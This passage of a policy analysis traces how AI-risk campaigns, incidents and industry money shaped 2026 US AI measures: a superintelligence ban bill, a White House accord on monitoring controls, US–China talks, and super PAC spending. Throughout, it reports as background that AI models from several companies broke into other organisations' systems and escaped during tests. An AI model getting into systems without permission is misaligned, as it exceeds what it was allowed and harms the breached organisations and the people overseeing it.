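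OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems without permission in July. The bill might ban AI that already exists, depending on whether a system must meet all the criteria or only some. ControlAI's allies had asked for a ban on much more powerful AI, so the sponsors seem to have taken the idea of a ban from the campaigners and part of the definition from the news.

The bill had no realistic chance in the Republican Congress, but other politicians have built on it. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that Abdul El-Sayed, who will join the Senate in January, based his own AI plan on the bill and would also ban recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the bill, plans a separate one on self-improving systems. These plans are decent evidence that one wing of the Democratic Party has taken up the campaigns' call for a ban.

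### The White House accord

Six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes faults;
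- an independent outside auditor;
- a committee of independent board members, which receives the reports.

Amodei had asked for outside evaluators 17 days before the accord, and its outside auditor looks like a response to him, though it is weaker than what he proposed. He wanted evaluators to work inside the companies and examine the models, whereas the accord's auditor checks whether the companies' own controls work. The accord also has no way to set a common pace of development, which was Amodei's second proposal and the reason employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

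Talks about voluntary rules had also started before the essay. In June, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August to end the confusion over how the process would work. The administration didn't publish the resulting framework. Campaign groups asked it to do so in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needed the document to write its own rules. People also need the document to trace where the accord came from.

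The companies had good reasons to want this accord, which let them show concern after a summer of break-ins without taking on new legal duties. It also let Trump reject regulation while appearing to have dealt with the problem. The Biden administration obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023, before most of the campaigns began, so a White House evidently doesn't need much campaign pressure to ask for them.

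The accord mentions models that hack or gain unintended access to technical systems. Before July 2026, a one-page text on AI safety would probably have started with weapons or bias, so this wording suggests that the incidents influenced the accord. The campaigners' best claim is that they influenced it indirectly. By September, senators, company heads and employees were all asking for limits, and an administration that opposed limits may have thought it had to offer something. This is plausible, but only someone present at the discussions could confirm it.

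According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Officials and the six companies met again on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

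### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in the last week of September and agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders adopted the term "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry continued to write "AI".

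Two years earlier, scientists at the Venice dialogue had asked states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies, and an incident channel would be one way to do that. But a direct line is an obvious way for rivals to avoid dangerous misunderstandings, and Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. The idea is less distinctive than the black box, which hardly anyone outside one meeting had thought of. American and Chinese officials had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, so the later government dialogue revived an existing practice.

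Trade officials handled the visible preparations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during economic consultations just before the summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the trade talks, also spoke for the American side on AI afterwards. The scientists, some of whom advise the Chinese government, may still have played a role, but there is no public trace of one in these talks.

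Incidents and self-interest explain more of the US-China talks than the campaigns do. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government would reassure the other if runaway AI agents broke into its infrastructure, a practical question after the summer of 2026. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought Trump felt free to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead in the AI race. If Chan is right, the talks came partly from a belief nearly opposite to the one most campaigners wanted Trump to hold.

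The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must always remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. That goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the new agreement in a television interview, and it is hard to hold either side to it without a public text.

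The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought those curbs and the midterm results could test the relationship. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

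### How much the incidents explain

The Hugging Face break-in came after SB 1047, SB 53 and the 99–1 vote, so it can't have influenced them. It could have influenced everything in September 2026, and there is a good deal of evidence that it did. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office justified the ban by citing the Hugging Face case, three incidents in which Anthropic's models had got into other organisations' systems, and one involving Meta. ExecutiveGov reports that early that month, ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills.

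The calculation about quotations also applies to incidents. A senator who had wanted a ban for years would still mention last month's break-in, because it makes the best opening for a speech. The timing is more persuasive evidence that the break-in mattered. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but no member of Congress proposed one for eleven months. The proposal came two months after the break-in became public.

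The incidents don't explain why anyone responded with a ban. A company whose models escape during a test has a security problem, and the natural remedies are better security and legal liability. Members of Congress have proposed both. Crowell & Moring describe a bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer for federal standards on the safe use of AI agents, and one by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy to make the companies that build and operate agents liable for hacking. Prohibiting superintelligence is a much larger step, and campaigners were arguing for it before the incidents. So the incidents probably determined when Congress acted, and the campaigners probably determined some of what it considered, roughly as Kingdon would predict.

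The FRONTIER Act may offer a better test than any of the bills above, because it has one version from before the events and one from after. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, too soon for the break-in to have influenced the text much. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and Broadband Breakfast reports that it would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on them. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement.

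Each change seems to have a different cause. Democrats had just won the House and no longer needed to give up state laws to win Republican votes, which is enough to explain the first change. The summer's incidents are a natural explanation for the wider incident reporting. The rules on recursive self-improvement are the most likely sign of influence from people who worry about AGI, since none of the publicised break-ins involved a model that was building its successor. Amodei, Casar and "AI 2027" had all warned about recursive self-improvement. If Trahan's office ever releases its drafts and the comments it received, researchers could find out which of these warnings it acted on.

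### Companies and money

Laws are harder to trace to campaigns because companies haven't all opposed limits on AI. They have wanted different things from one another and from one year to the next. Most of the industry wants a single federal standard to replace state laws. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 passed, and estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects, based on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI. Anthropic, however, has funded political campaigns for stricter rules.

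Much of this money goes through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the industry-backed network, launched in August 2025, after the 99–1 vote and a month before Newsom signed SB 53. Its election spending therefore can't explain the vote and had very little time to affect the bill.

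Meta set up its own super PAC to fight state regulation, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). On the other side, Brad Carson, who had told Daniel Faggella's supporters that AI should remain a tool, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, another former member of Congress. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that Public First's political group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's share makes it hard to treat the campaign and the companies' interests as separate causes of anything Congress does next. Anthropic's rivals accuse it of seeking rules that would burden smaller competitors, but a sincere fear of AI would produce the same donations.

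The midterm results on 3 November gave both networks something to boast about:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | One light federal standard | Stricter oversight |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races still uncalled | 10 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 85% of Leading the Future's candidates were elected, against 59%. But Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would have won anyway, and a win rate mostly reflects how cautiously a group picks its candidates.

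The most often cited race is also less clear than people suggest. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Scripps News reports that he blamed AI "oligarchs". But Public First spent $15 million to help him, so on those figures money alone doesn't explain his defeat. The result may still have frightened other legislators. It also angered OpenAI's employees, and after they protested, the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

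By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a late exception in which industry groups put $4.8 million into a Senate race in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points, and their candidate lost.

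Scott Wiener won a seat in the House. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him. Wiener had already written California's AI laws when the money arrived, so the money did not bring them about. The laws attracted the money, which then helped him win.

Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show whether AI itself mattered to voters as much as campaigners had hoped. Voters passed over 40 local ballot measures to restrict data centres, and many of those voters were probably thinking about their electricity bills. HR NEWS noted just before the election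 that voters still didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

Money may matter more in Congress than it did at the polls, because blocking a bill takes far fewer votes than passing one. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto from Trump would take eleven, as well as two-thirds of the House. A super PAC that keeps a handful of Republican senators loyal can stop nearly any bill, and it would be hard to trace the bill's failure to the super PAC.

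### Ranking the cases

The two rankings below assess how strong the evidence is that people campaigning about AGI or catastrophic risk changed each outcome, and how binding each outcome is. Both are judgements based on public sources, and private records could change the first.

| Outcome | Evidence of influence | Binding force | Who has to do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 1st | Joint last | Nobody, because Newsom vetoed it |
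| SB 53 | 2nd | 1st | Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents, or risk fines |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3rd | Joint last | Nobody, unless Congress passes it |
| 99–1 vote | 4th | 2nd | Nobody has a new duty, but states can still enforce their own AI laws |
| White House accord | 5th | 3rd | Six companies have promised controls and audits, with no set penalty |
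| US-China dialogue | 6th | 4th | Two governments have agreed to talk and to report incidents |

SB 1047 has the strongest evidence because a campaign group officially sponsored it, although the governor vetoed it. SB 53 ranks slightly lower because the governor's experts and the companies both had a large part in it. The order of the next two is debatable. Campaigners of all kinds clearly changed the 99–1 vote, which would rank second if the question were about campaigning in general.

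A campaign group can write a strict bill if it finds one willing legislator, but many more people must agree before the bill binds anyone, and they usually weaken it. SB 53 is the only outcome near the top of both rankings. It got there after a veto, an expert report and the removal of most of what the companies had objected to.

The accord could rise in the second ranking because the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might treat a company's failure to hold a publicly promised audit as a deceptive practice. Baker Botts reports that the commission is investigating several AI developers. The accord could also fall, because it commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards together, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.
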